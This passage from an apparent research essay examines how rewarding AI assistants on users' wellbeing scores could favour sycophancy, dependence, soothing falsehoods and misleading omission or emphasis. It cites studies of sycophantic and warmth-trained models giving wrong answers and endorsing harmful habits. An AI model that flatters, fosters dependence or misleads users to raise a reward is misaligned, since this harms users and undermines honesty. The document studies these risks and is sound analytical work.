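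A standard calculation shows how little. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an assistant and asks users to rate their lives from 0 to 10 three months later. The number of people needed for each version, called an arm of the trial, is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

where SD is the standard deviation of the answers and the effect is the true difference between the two averages. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a standard deviation of 2 and an effect of 0.02 points, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 4 ÷ 0.0004, or about 157,000 people in each arm.

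An average effect of 0.02 points can still matter. It would result if one user in fifty gained a full point and nobody else changed, which among 100 million users would be two million people. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect.

| True effect on a 0–10 scale | What it could represent | People per arm |
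|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Kirk's mood lift of 2.5 points in 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | One user in ten gains a point | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | One user in fifty gains a point | 157,000 |
| 0.01 | One user in a hundred gains a point | 627,000 |

The table assumes the same standard deviation throughout, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a developer could detect a misleading lift in mood with a small fraction of the data needed to detect a modest improvement in people's lives.

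The developer could somewhat reduce the number of people needed by asking everyone the same question at the start. If first and later answers correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first removes a quarter of the variance, and the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.02 falls to about 118,000 people in each arm. But if only 37% of people answered the follow-up, as in the Character.AI study, the developer would have to enrol about 318,000 in each arm, even if those who dropped out were no different from those who stayed.

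A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, and it would be a good way to compare two finished versions of an assistant. Training is harder because the algorithm has to learn which replies to make more common. A user who receives 40 replies a week will have received 480 by the time she fills in a questionnaire three months later. The simplest method gives all 480 the same credit for her score, including the one that persuaded her to see a doctor and the one that converted a recipe to metric.

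Developers could try using a model that predicts users' later answers, as Anderson and colleagues propose, or one that simulates users' hindsight. But a model that predicts real follow-ups has to learn from the same sparse and noisy answers. If it relies on same-day mood because mood is easier to predict, training on its predictions will again reward short-term mood.

Measuring wellbeing later also allows training to reward slower forms of influence, such as gradually lowering Tomas's standards. Kirk's experiment suggests that repeated conversations can change beliefs that a single conversation does not. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after a single session, there was no detectable difference. Nobody had trained the models to change this belief, but if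 the change happened to raise wellbeing scores, a long-horizon reward would favour it.

The noise in late scores offers some protection, because an algorithm that can't detect slow help will also have trouble detecting slow manipulation. But manipulation may be easier to learn. Useful help varies from person to person, since one user needs a doctor and another needs to apologise to his brother, whereas an assistant can give almost everyone the same remark that most people have it worse. If that remark raises scores even slightly for most users, its effect will be easier to find in the data than the effect of good advice that only a few people needed.

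## Can a user's growing dependence raise the score?

A wellbeing score can also rise because a user has come to need the assistant. Dependence is reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to manage without it. It could raise the score in three steps:

1. The assistant relieves a person's distress, so she goes back to it the next time.
2. She turns to friends, relatives or professionals less often, and gets less practice at calming herself down.
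3. The developer collects her score only while she has the assistant, so nobody finds out how she would feel without it.

Suppose Nadia, who is recently divorced, rates her life at 6.0 and rings her sister most evenings. She starts talking to an assistant, which is easier to talk to and never busy, and after six months she seldom rings her sister. She now reports 6.5. Without the assistant she would report 5.0, because her evenings would be empty and the sisters have got out of the habit of talking. The training data include her gain of 0.5, but not the score she would report without the assistant, which is now one point lower than when she started.

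An outage might reveal the problem, but a reward based on weekly changes would credit the assistant with the user's recovery afterwards. Suppose the assistant is down for a week and Nadia answers the questionnaire anyway. Her score falls by 1.5, but there are no replies that week to penalise. When the assistant returns, her score rises by 1.5, and training makes that week's replies more likely. The assistant is rewarded for relieving distress that its own absence caused, much as a cigarette relieves a smoker's craving.

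### Do people turn away from other help?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people usually start getting emotional support from chatbots by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a warm answer. The next time something goes wrong, perhaps late at night, they turn to the assistant because no friend is awake.

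Their main evidence comes from a joint MIT and OpenAI trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

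Among people assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topic, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and among those assigned impersonal topics they were negligible. Because people were randomly assigned to these groups, the difference between personal and impersonal topics is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI shift people's preferences. But these are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on them.

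The trial also measured emotional dependence by asking how distressed participants felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they thought they needed it. Some of its findings are based on comparisons between randomly assigned groups, and others on comparisons between people who chose to use the chatbot more or less.

| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness after four weeks | Emotional dependence |
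|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Researchers, at random | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | Slightly lower | Lower |
| More time per day | Participants | Higher | Higher |

The last row has had the most influence on public discussion, but it is the weakest evidence of harm because lonely people may talk to ChatGPT for longer. The first two rows also need some caution, because the analysis adjusted for time spent, which differed between the groups. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely or less dependent without one.

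In the first row, personal conversations moved people's preferences towards AI the most, yet the people who had them reported less emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. This also complicates the mechanism, because preferring to confide in an assistant is evidently not the same as being distressed without it.

### Feeling understood

A sycophantic assistant might displace other people by making conversations with them seem like more effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in several experiments in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, the sycophantic group expected to need more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) than the neutral group to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same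 problem. They also felt more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had already talked it through enough. If Nadia feels that way, she has less reason to ring her sister, even if the assistant never discourages her from doing so.

The longest of the experiments lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Some had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and others had none. The main differences between the sycophantic and neutral versions were these:

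| Measure | Result with the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|
| How people felt after each conversation | Better |
| Preference for advice from friends and family over AI | Smaller, by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Emotional wellbeing | No detectable difference |

As with the relationship-seeking models, measuring users' mood after each chat or their general mood in a later questionnaire would not have lowered the sycophantic assistant's score. Only a question about users' social lives would have lowered it.

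The drop in social satisfaction is small, and people did not see less of each other. Ibrahim and colleagues think the change was in perception. With the neutral assistant, people felt better understood by those around them than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic one the difference was only 0.13. Nadia's sister may be as kind as ever and still compare badly with something that always agrees. This supports the early part of the mechanism, in which other help starts to look less attractive, but not the later part, in which people stop using it. Three weeks may have been too short for people to stop. The researchers also made an effect more likely by picking situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

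Users also seem unlikely to avoid such an assistant on their own. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### When people stop using AI

The mechanism's last step is about how people feel without the assistant, so the most direct evidence comes from taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao and colleagues had 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

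Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. They met more people in person (by 0.18) and felt better supported (by 0.10), and they did not work noticeably more or less. Their mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change detectably. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

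These effects are small but surprising, given what participants used AI for. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore replace some contact with other people even when it isn't used for companionship. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. However, only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned such substitution, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

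Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day. This would make sense if the habit of asking other people fades over months or years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

The result supports the second step of the argument about dependence, because people saw more of each other once the assistant was gone. But it counts against the third step, at least for typical users. If most participants had been like Nadia, their scores should have dropped sharply when they lost access. Instead, their mood held steady and they became less lonely. Within two weeks, they seem to have recovered some of what they had lost through using AI.

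But the trial probably excluded the most dependent people. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who felt unable to get through an evening without ChatGPT would probably have refused. Participants also knew which group they were in, and may have expected a long break to do them good. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference.

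The evidence of a hidden loss is clearer in arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, the GPT-5 group did better while they had it. They then solved 71% of the problems without it, compared with 77% in the group that had worked alone throughout. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% to 74%, but its rules for excluding participants may have left the AI group weaker at math from the start.

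This is the same pattern as in Nadia's case, where scores are higher with the assistant, and lower without it, than if she had never used it. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and coping with a divorce is very different from subtracting fractions. The comparison between kinds of help may be more useful. People who said they had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use it, so this doesn't show that the kind of help caused the difference. Still, it suggests that an assistant can help without making people less capable, and a reward based on scores with the assistant present doesn't favor that kind of help.

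### Companion chatbots

Dependence is probably strongest among people who use chatbots for company, but most of the evidence about them is correlational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. The 12% who gave companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing than the rest (a regression coefficient of −0.48). The researchers suggest that relying on chatbots may build a habit of turning to them instead of people, or that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from them.

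A more worrying result for a wellbeing reward is that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.27. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the measure of intensity includes time spent and also whether people feel "out of touch" after a while without their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Average agreement with the second statement was 5.0 out of 7. A reward model trained on these users could learn that signs of attachment predict high scores, and favour replies that encourage attachment. But cheerfulness may explain the association, because the measure also includes pride in using chatbots, and cheerful people may be prouder of most things. The association did not appear in the smaller group who shared their chat histories.

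Following people over time only partly separates cause from effect. In the 12-month Character.AI study, less time with other people accounted for most of the link between continued heavy use and lower wellbeing. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with others, wellbeing and later chatbot use in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in month eight might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot because of the depression.

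In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict feeling less connected on a broader measure of social connection. On that broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Both processes could operate together, a vicious circle that Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) warns about.

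Some experiments are more reassuring. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

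Averages like these could still hide a serious problem in a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotional conversations were rare overall and made up a large share of use for only a small group, even among heavy users of voice mode. The company notes that platform-wide averages may not show effects on such a group. In the experiment with simulated users, training produced a model that treated a susceptible 2% differently from everyone else, and dependence could follow the same pattern.

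### What makes reliance harmful?

Reliance is often harmless. Short-sighted people may need glasses to drive, and people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but that doesn't make glasses or insulin bad for them. Showing that users would feel worse without the assistant therefore isn't enough to show that their reliance is harmful, because they would also feel worse without anything else that helps them.

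Compare Nadia with Walter, a housebound widower who has nobody to ring:

| | Before the assistant | With it | If he or she lost it | Gain seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Walter | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Both would lose 1.5 points if the assistant disappeared. Walter would return to where he started, so his reliance is like wearing spectacles, which correct short sight without causing it. Nadia would end up a point below where she started, because the assistant has created part of her need for it.

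Even this may not settle whether she is worse off. By her own scores, she is better off on average as long as she has the assistant more than two-thirds of the time, since 6.5 × ⅔ + 5.0 × ⅓ = 6.0. Most assistants are available far more often than that. If she can count on having hers for life, and if the score captures everything that matters, her dependence does her very little harm.

Both conditions are doubtful. One company controls Nadia's assistant and can raise the price, change its personality or withdraw it, whereas any optician can replace a pair of spectacles. She would probably lose the assistant suddenly, possibly during a crisis. Her score also leaves out the effect on her sister, who may miss the calls and may one day need Nadia's help.

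Marriage is a harder comparison. People depend on their spouses and suffer terribly when they lose them, but few would call that a reason not to marry. Yet if a husband gradually became his wife's only confidant because he was rewarded whenever she said she was happy, her friends would be right to worry, however happy she said she was. The process seems wrong because it favours her need for him whether or not that need is good for her.

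The loss may also be avoidable. Suppose a different version of the assistant helps Nadia in the evenings but often suggests that she ring her sister. She reports 6.4 with it and would report 6.3 without it. Most people would prefer this version, because she is almost as satisfied and would lose much less if she stopped using it. But a reward based on her score would be 0.1 higher for the first version. This is a stronger objection than reliance alone, and it applies even if most users benefit from the assistant overall.

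### Measuring during a break

A developer could look for hidden losses by asking some users to stop using the assistant for a while and collecting their scores during the break. The choice of comparison matters. Comparing users' scores during the break with their scores before it would show a drop of 1.5 for both Nadia and Walter. That measures how much they currently get from the assistant, and the figure grows as they become more dependent. To find the harm, one has to compare them with similar people who never had it:

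hidden loss = score of people who never had the assistant − score of its users during a break.

For people like Nadia, the result is 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0, and for people like Walter it is zero. The fraction experiments used this design, with both groups working without AI at the end. An assistant's developer could randomly assign new users to get access now or in six months, then pause the first group's access before the second group starts. As people who have never used AI become rarer, randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant and pausing access for both groups may be more practical. Nadia's scores under the two versions would differ by only 0.1 while she had access, but by 1.3 during the break.

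The length of the break affects what it measures. In the first few days, people may be irritable or unsure what to do because a routine has gone. After a few weeks, Nadia may have started ringing her sister again, and her score may be back at 6.0. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in daily social contact between the groups widened over the two weeks. A one-day break could therefore exaggerate the harm, while a long one could miss a loss that was real but reversible. Asking people repeatedly during the break would help to distinguish the disruption of a lost routine from a reversible loss.

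Compliance is another difficulty. Even with an $80 bonus and blocking software, 19% of those in the two-week group who finished the trial used an AI assistant during the break. People who can't stay away are the most important to include, because leaving them out of the analysis would make dependence look rarer than it is.

Taking the assistant away to see how far a user's score falls may be unethical when the user is in distress. Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18% of the most self-revealing conversations that Character.AI users shared with them. A person who talks to an assistant while having such thoughts may have nobody else to talk to, and removing it could put their life at risk.

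Consent and a promise of restored access would not be enough in such cases. A developer would at least have to exclude people at risk, let anyone end the break immediately and provide a human to talk to. But then the results would apply mainly to people who can manage without the assistant, and human support would raise some of the scores. For the people excluded, a safer experiment would keep the assistant available and randomly vary how often it encourages them to contact someone they trust. The developer could then ask whether they had, and whether they had someone to call on a bad night.

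## What happens to honest bad news and justified sadness?

A wellbeing score can also fall because an assistant did its job by telling the user the truth. A woman who learns from an assistant that her cancer has no cure may sleep badly for weeks, and a man who realises with its help that he treated his sister unfairly will feel guilty. If the score is the reward, training makes such replies less likely. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the distress they cause is worth having.

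### When is a negative emotion warranted?

An emotion can fit the facts without being pleasant, useful or even right to feel. Fear fits a dangerous situation. Envy fits when a rival has something good that one lacks, though feeling it may be petty. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against concluding that an emotion doesn't fit merely because it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

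Whether an emotion fits its object is also separate from whether feeling it is in a person's interest. In *Two problems of fitting grief*, Schönherr imagines an evil dictator who promises not to torture you if you admire her. You then have an excellent reason to admire her, but she is no more admirable than before. Likewise, a mother whose husband has just died may have strong reasons not to let grief overwhelm her, because her children need her, but her grief still fits her loss. Negative emotions are unpleasant, so people almost always have some reason of this kind to be rid of them.

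A warranted negative emotion is sadness, fear, guilt or anger that fits the facts of a person's situation. Its strength must also fit, so terror about a head cold is unwarranted. When people can't know the facts, we can ask whether the emotion fits the evidence they have. A woman waiting for biopsy results has reason to be afraid even if the lump turns out to be harmless.

Plenty of distress is unwarranted. If a man blames himself for a crash he couldn't have prevented, an assistant that helps him see that he wasn't at fault leaves him better informed and happier, and a wellbeing reward would work well. But his score would be just as low if he had caused the crash, and the reward would then favour talking him out of guilt he ought to feel.

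### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gives the best-known argument that even when people feel well, it matters whether their feelings fit their situation. He imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe that it was all happening. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person as well as have the experiences.

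In 1989 Nozick added a case that doesn't involve a machine. A man is proud of his art and happy with his family, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. He would report a good mood and also score highly on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, since he judges his life by what he believes about it. If his life is still going badly, life satisfaction can be as misleading as momentary mood.

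Hedonists hold that only the pleasure and pain people feel affect their wellbeing, so they think this man's life is going well for him. They also question what the machine example proves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that most readers in several studies didn't want to plug in, but that some of them gave reasons a hedonist could accept. For example, Nozick's original machine lets people out every two years to choose new experiences, and 9% of those who refused it in one study said roughly that the exits would be depressing.

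*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* notes that others may refuse because they doubt the machine would work or don't want to abandon relatives. People may also prefer the life they already have. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) argues that this status quo bias distorts judgements about Nozick's scenario and tries to construct a fairer one. According to *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), answers change greatly when researchers reverse the status quo, for instance by telling people they are already in a machine and asking whether they would leave.

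These findings weaken the machine example, but they don't show that hedonism is true, and the deceived artist is harder to explain away as a preference for the familiar. A developer can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because hedonists also value true beliefs when false ones lead to pain later. They would object to an assistant that makes people feel better now but leaves them much worse off later. They disagree with Nozick about cases where the comforting falsehood never causes any pain.

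### Three cases

Suppose three people write to an assistant. Helen has lung cancer that has spread, and she asks whether the chemotherapy she starts next week will cure her. Omar's café loses £5,000 a month, and he has £25,000 left. He asks whether he should keep going. Daniel, whose brother died two months ago, asks why he still cries at work.

The assistant can answer each of them truthfully or soothingly. No trial has compared these replies, so the results in the table are judgements about what is likely.

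| Person | Reply | Mood tonight | Life satisfaction in six months | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | Truthful: chemotherapy may give her more time but won't cure her | Much lower | Uncertain | Decide whether the treatment is worth it, and plan her remaining time |
| Helen | Soothing: many people respond very well | Higher | Uncertain | The same, but she doesn't know that she needs to |
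| Omar | Truthful: his money will last five months | Lower | Probably higher | Close early and keep most of his savings |
| Omar | Soothing: every new business has a hard first year | Higher | Probably lower | Less each month |
| Daniel | Truthful: he has lost someone who mattered, and two months is not long | Perhaps lower | About the same, or lower | Mourn his brother, and talk to others who miss him |
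| Daniel | Soothing: his brother would want him to be happy, so he should book a holiday | Higher | About the same, or higher | The same, but he is less likely to do it |

Omar's case is the easiest to judge with a late score. If he closes the café after a month, he has about £20,000 left, before the costs of closing. If he carries on, he has nothing after five months, and a questionnaire in the sixth will probably reflect that. But this works only if the questionnaire comes after the money runs out. With £40,000 in the bank, he would have lasted eight months, and he would still have been hopeful when he answered the same questionnaire, and perhaps grateful for the encouragement.

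For Helen, the false belief matters because it can change her decision. *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) reports that chemotherapy for cancers like hers usually extends life by weeks or months and often has serious side effects. It cites earlier studies in which patients would accept toxic treatment for even a 1% chance of cure, but would refuse it for a substantially longer life with no chance of cure. If Helen is like these patients, her choice will depend on whether she believes she could be cured. She won't give a later score if she dies within six months. If she does give one, it could be high with either choice, because she might be glad of a spring spent with her grandchildren, or hope might keep her cheerful in the clinic.

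In Daniel's case, waiting longer to collect the score may not help. Schönherr cites research suggesting that about half of people are resilient after a bereavement, and that they often return to their earlier level of wellbeing within four months. Daniel may therefore report the same life satisfaction at six months whichever reply he gets, so the truthful reply would score no higher despite the harder weeks in between. The soothing reply may even score higher if it helps him think about his brother less. A late score could detect the harm if avoiding grief made people worse off later, but it wouldn't favor the truthful reply if avoiding grief left them feeling no worse.

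In an extreme version, which Schönherr discusses, the philosopher Dan Moller imagines "super-resilient" aliens who care deeply for their spouses while they are alive. When a spouse dies suddenly, they shrug and check what is on television, and they often remarry within weeks. Their wellbeing scores would hardly dip. A reward based on those scores, whether collected early or late, would favour making people more like these aliens. Many people would find that a terrible result, though a consistent hedonist might welcome it.

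Philosophers disagree about how long grief remains a fitting response to a loss. If Daniel's grief is fitting because he loved his brother and his brother died, it will always be fitting, since those facts will never change. If it is fitting only while he still loves his brother, it may one day stop being fitting, but Schönherr points out that grief commonly fades faster than love. Oded Na'aman argues instead that having grieved is itself a reason to grieve less, so grief gradually becomes less justified. Even on that view, an assistant that distracts Daniel from the start prevents the grieving that would have justified moving on.

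None of this means that an assistant should keep Daniel sad. Schönherr thinks we should probably reject any theory on which it is rational, all things considered, to grieve forever. Nozick (1989) also insists in *The examined life* that inner experiences matter, even if other things matter too. Daniel has good reasons to feel better eventually, and the only fair objection to the soothing reply is that it treats feeling better as the sole consideration.

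### Patients, doctors and false hope

Helen's situation is common, and researchers have studied how patients rate the doctors who handle it. Weeks and colleagues studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked them how likely they had thought chemotherapy was to cure them. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give it.

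Patients also reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave them as much information as they wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. The researchers combined these five answers into a score from 0 to 100.

| Patient's rating of doctors' communication | Did not give the correct answer: lung cancer | Did not give the correct answer: colorectal cancer |
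|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for other differences between patients, the odds of an inaccurate answer were 1.90 times as high with a perfect rating as with a rating below 80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). This doesn't mean misunderstanding was 90% more common. An increase from 61% to 74%, as among the lung cancer patients, raises the odds from about 1.6 to 2.8, a ratio of roughly 1.8.

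Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors who convey more optimism as better communicators, so honest oncologists may receive lower ratings. The study can't establish this because nobody recorded what the doctors said, and hopeful patients may simply give higher ratings. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol add that patients may answer such questions to express a positive attitude rather than to estimate their chances. If so, some of the 69% and 81% may have understood their prognosis.

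The rating also measures approval, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a wellbeing score. Patients interviewed after their first course of chemotherapy had ended were not significantly less likely to give an inaccurate answer than those interviewed earlier. If false hope can persist through treatment, a developer can't assume that a few months of experience will correct it and lower a later score.

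### Advice that takes the user's side

Guilt is another unpleasant emotion that can be worth having, because it may lead people to apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers to judge them. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time on average.

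Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved. People whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

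Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones, since readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also didn't measure wellbeing. Hearing that you did nothing wrong presumably feels better that evening, while losing a friend could lower your life satisfaction on a later questionnaire. But part of the harm falls on the friend who never gets an apology, and his score isn't in the training data unless he uses the same assistant.

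### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A wellbeing reward would probably make an assistant warmer, since warmth raised users' mood in the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Warmth can reduce honesty even if nobody rewards false statements. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

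The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) The increase varied with what the user had said:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
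| Question from a user who expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question from a user who states a false belief | 11 points |

In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same name (2026), most models dismiss the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model may treat it as an interesting idea.

A wellbeing reward would most strongly encourage a model to cheer up sad users, and the accuracy gap was widest for them. The damage would also be easy to miss. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in the smallest model's general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, errors changed much less or fell, so retraining itself probably didn't cause the problem.

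The models in this study learned from written examples, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be with a wellbeing reward. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether developers could avoid the effect by training for warmth and accuracy together.

Some evidence suggests that they could. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice at work to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without saying who had written the replies. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones and considered them warmer too. The models' lead grew when raters were asked about long-term benefit. But these were raters' predictions, and the researchers had removed distressing posts, where warmth and honesty are most likely to conflict.

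The amount of warmth also seems to matter. Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, tested six models on 80 artificial messages. Each message described an unhealthy habit and asked the assistant to go along with it. Each model answered every message three times, once with no instructions, once with an instruction to be supportive and friendly, and once with an instruction to strongly validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o then scored all 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on six qualities.

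| Quality of the reply | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Declines unsafe requests | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The supportive instruction made replies more empathetic without significantly reducing safety overall. The stronger instruction did not increase empathy further, and it lowered every other measure. When one user asked for encouragement to extend a streak of days without speaking to anyone, several replies praised this as "fierce independence".

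Two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2, stayed about as safe under every instruction, so the loss is avoidable, at least when the pressure comes from an instruction. Pressure from training on a score might be harder to resist, because it changes the model itself and continues as long as more validation raises the score.

### Making honesty a separate constraint

A developer could respond by making honesty a strict constraint instead of adding an honesty score to the wellbeing score. Training would first rule out replies that contain false statements, then favour whichever remaining reply raises wellbeing most. This would prevent a large gain in mood from outweighing the penalty for a lie, which can happen in a weighted sum like the one Meta used to combine hearts with helpfulness and safety.

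Ruling out false replies would fix part of the problem, if the developer can detect them reliably. The assistant could no longer tell Helen that chemotherapy will probably cure her, or Omar that his accounts look healthy. But training would still favor the most soothing of the remaining replies, and a reply can mislead without containing a false sentence.

| Method | A reply to Helen in which everything is true | What she may not realise |
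|---|---|---|
| Omission | Explains that chemotherapy can lengthen life and ease symptoms | That it won't cure her |
| Emphasis | Mentions in half a sentence that a cure isn't expected, then spends five paragraphs on appointments and diet | That the half-sentence is the most important part |
| Timing | Suggests leaving the big questions until treatment is under way | That she needs the answers to decide whether to start |

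Doctors and patients already do something similar. Weeks and colleagues note that oncologists usually tell patients when a disease is incurable, so false statements can't explain most of patients' false hope. They cite an observational study of cancer care that found "collusion", in which doctor and patient move quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule and the patient comes away too optimistic.

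Lalwani and Salam found the same kind of emphasis in models given the strongly validating instruction, and called it "performative caution". In one case, a user planned a three-day fast after a weekend of normal eating. The assistant briefly mentioned the risks, then used the rest of its reply to give advice on managing the fast and hiding the tiredness from colleagues.

Omission may be even harder to catch in personal advice. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. They also give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you," which no fact-checker could mark as false.

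A stricter constraint would cover what the user ends up believing. A few days later, the developer could ask Helen how likely she thinks chemotherapy is to cure her, much as the interviewers did in the cancer study, and penalise the assistant if she is wrong. This would detect omissions and misleading emphasis, and also bad timing if she were asked before her decision. It would be expensive, and Helen might give a hopeful answer that she doesn't believe. She might also prefer not to know her prognosis, and then it would be wrong to force it on her to get a correct answer.

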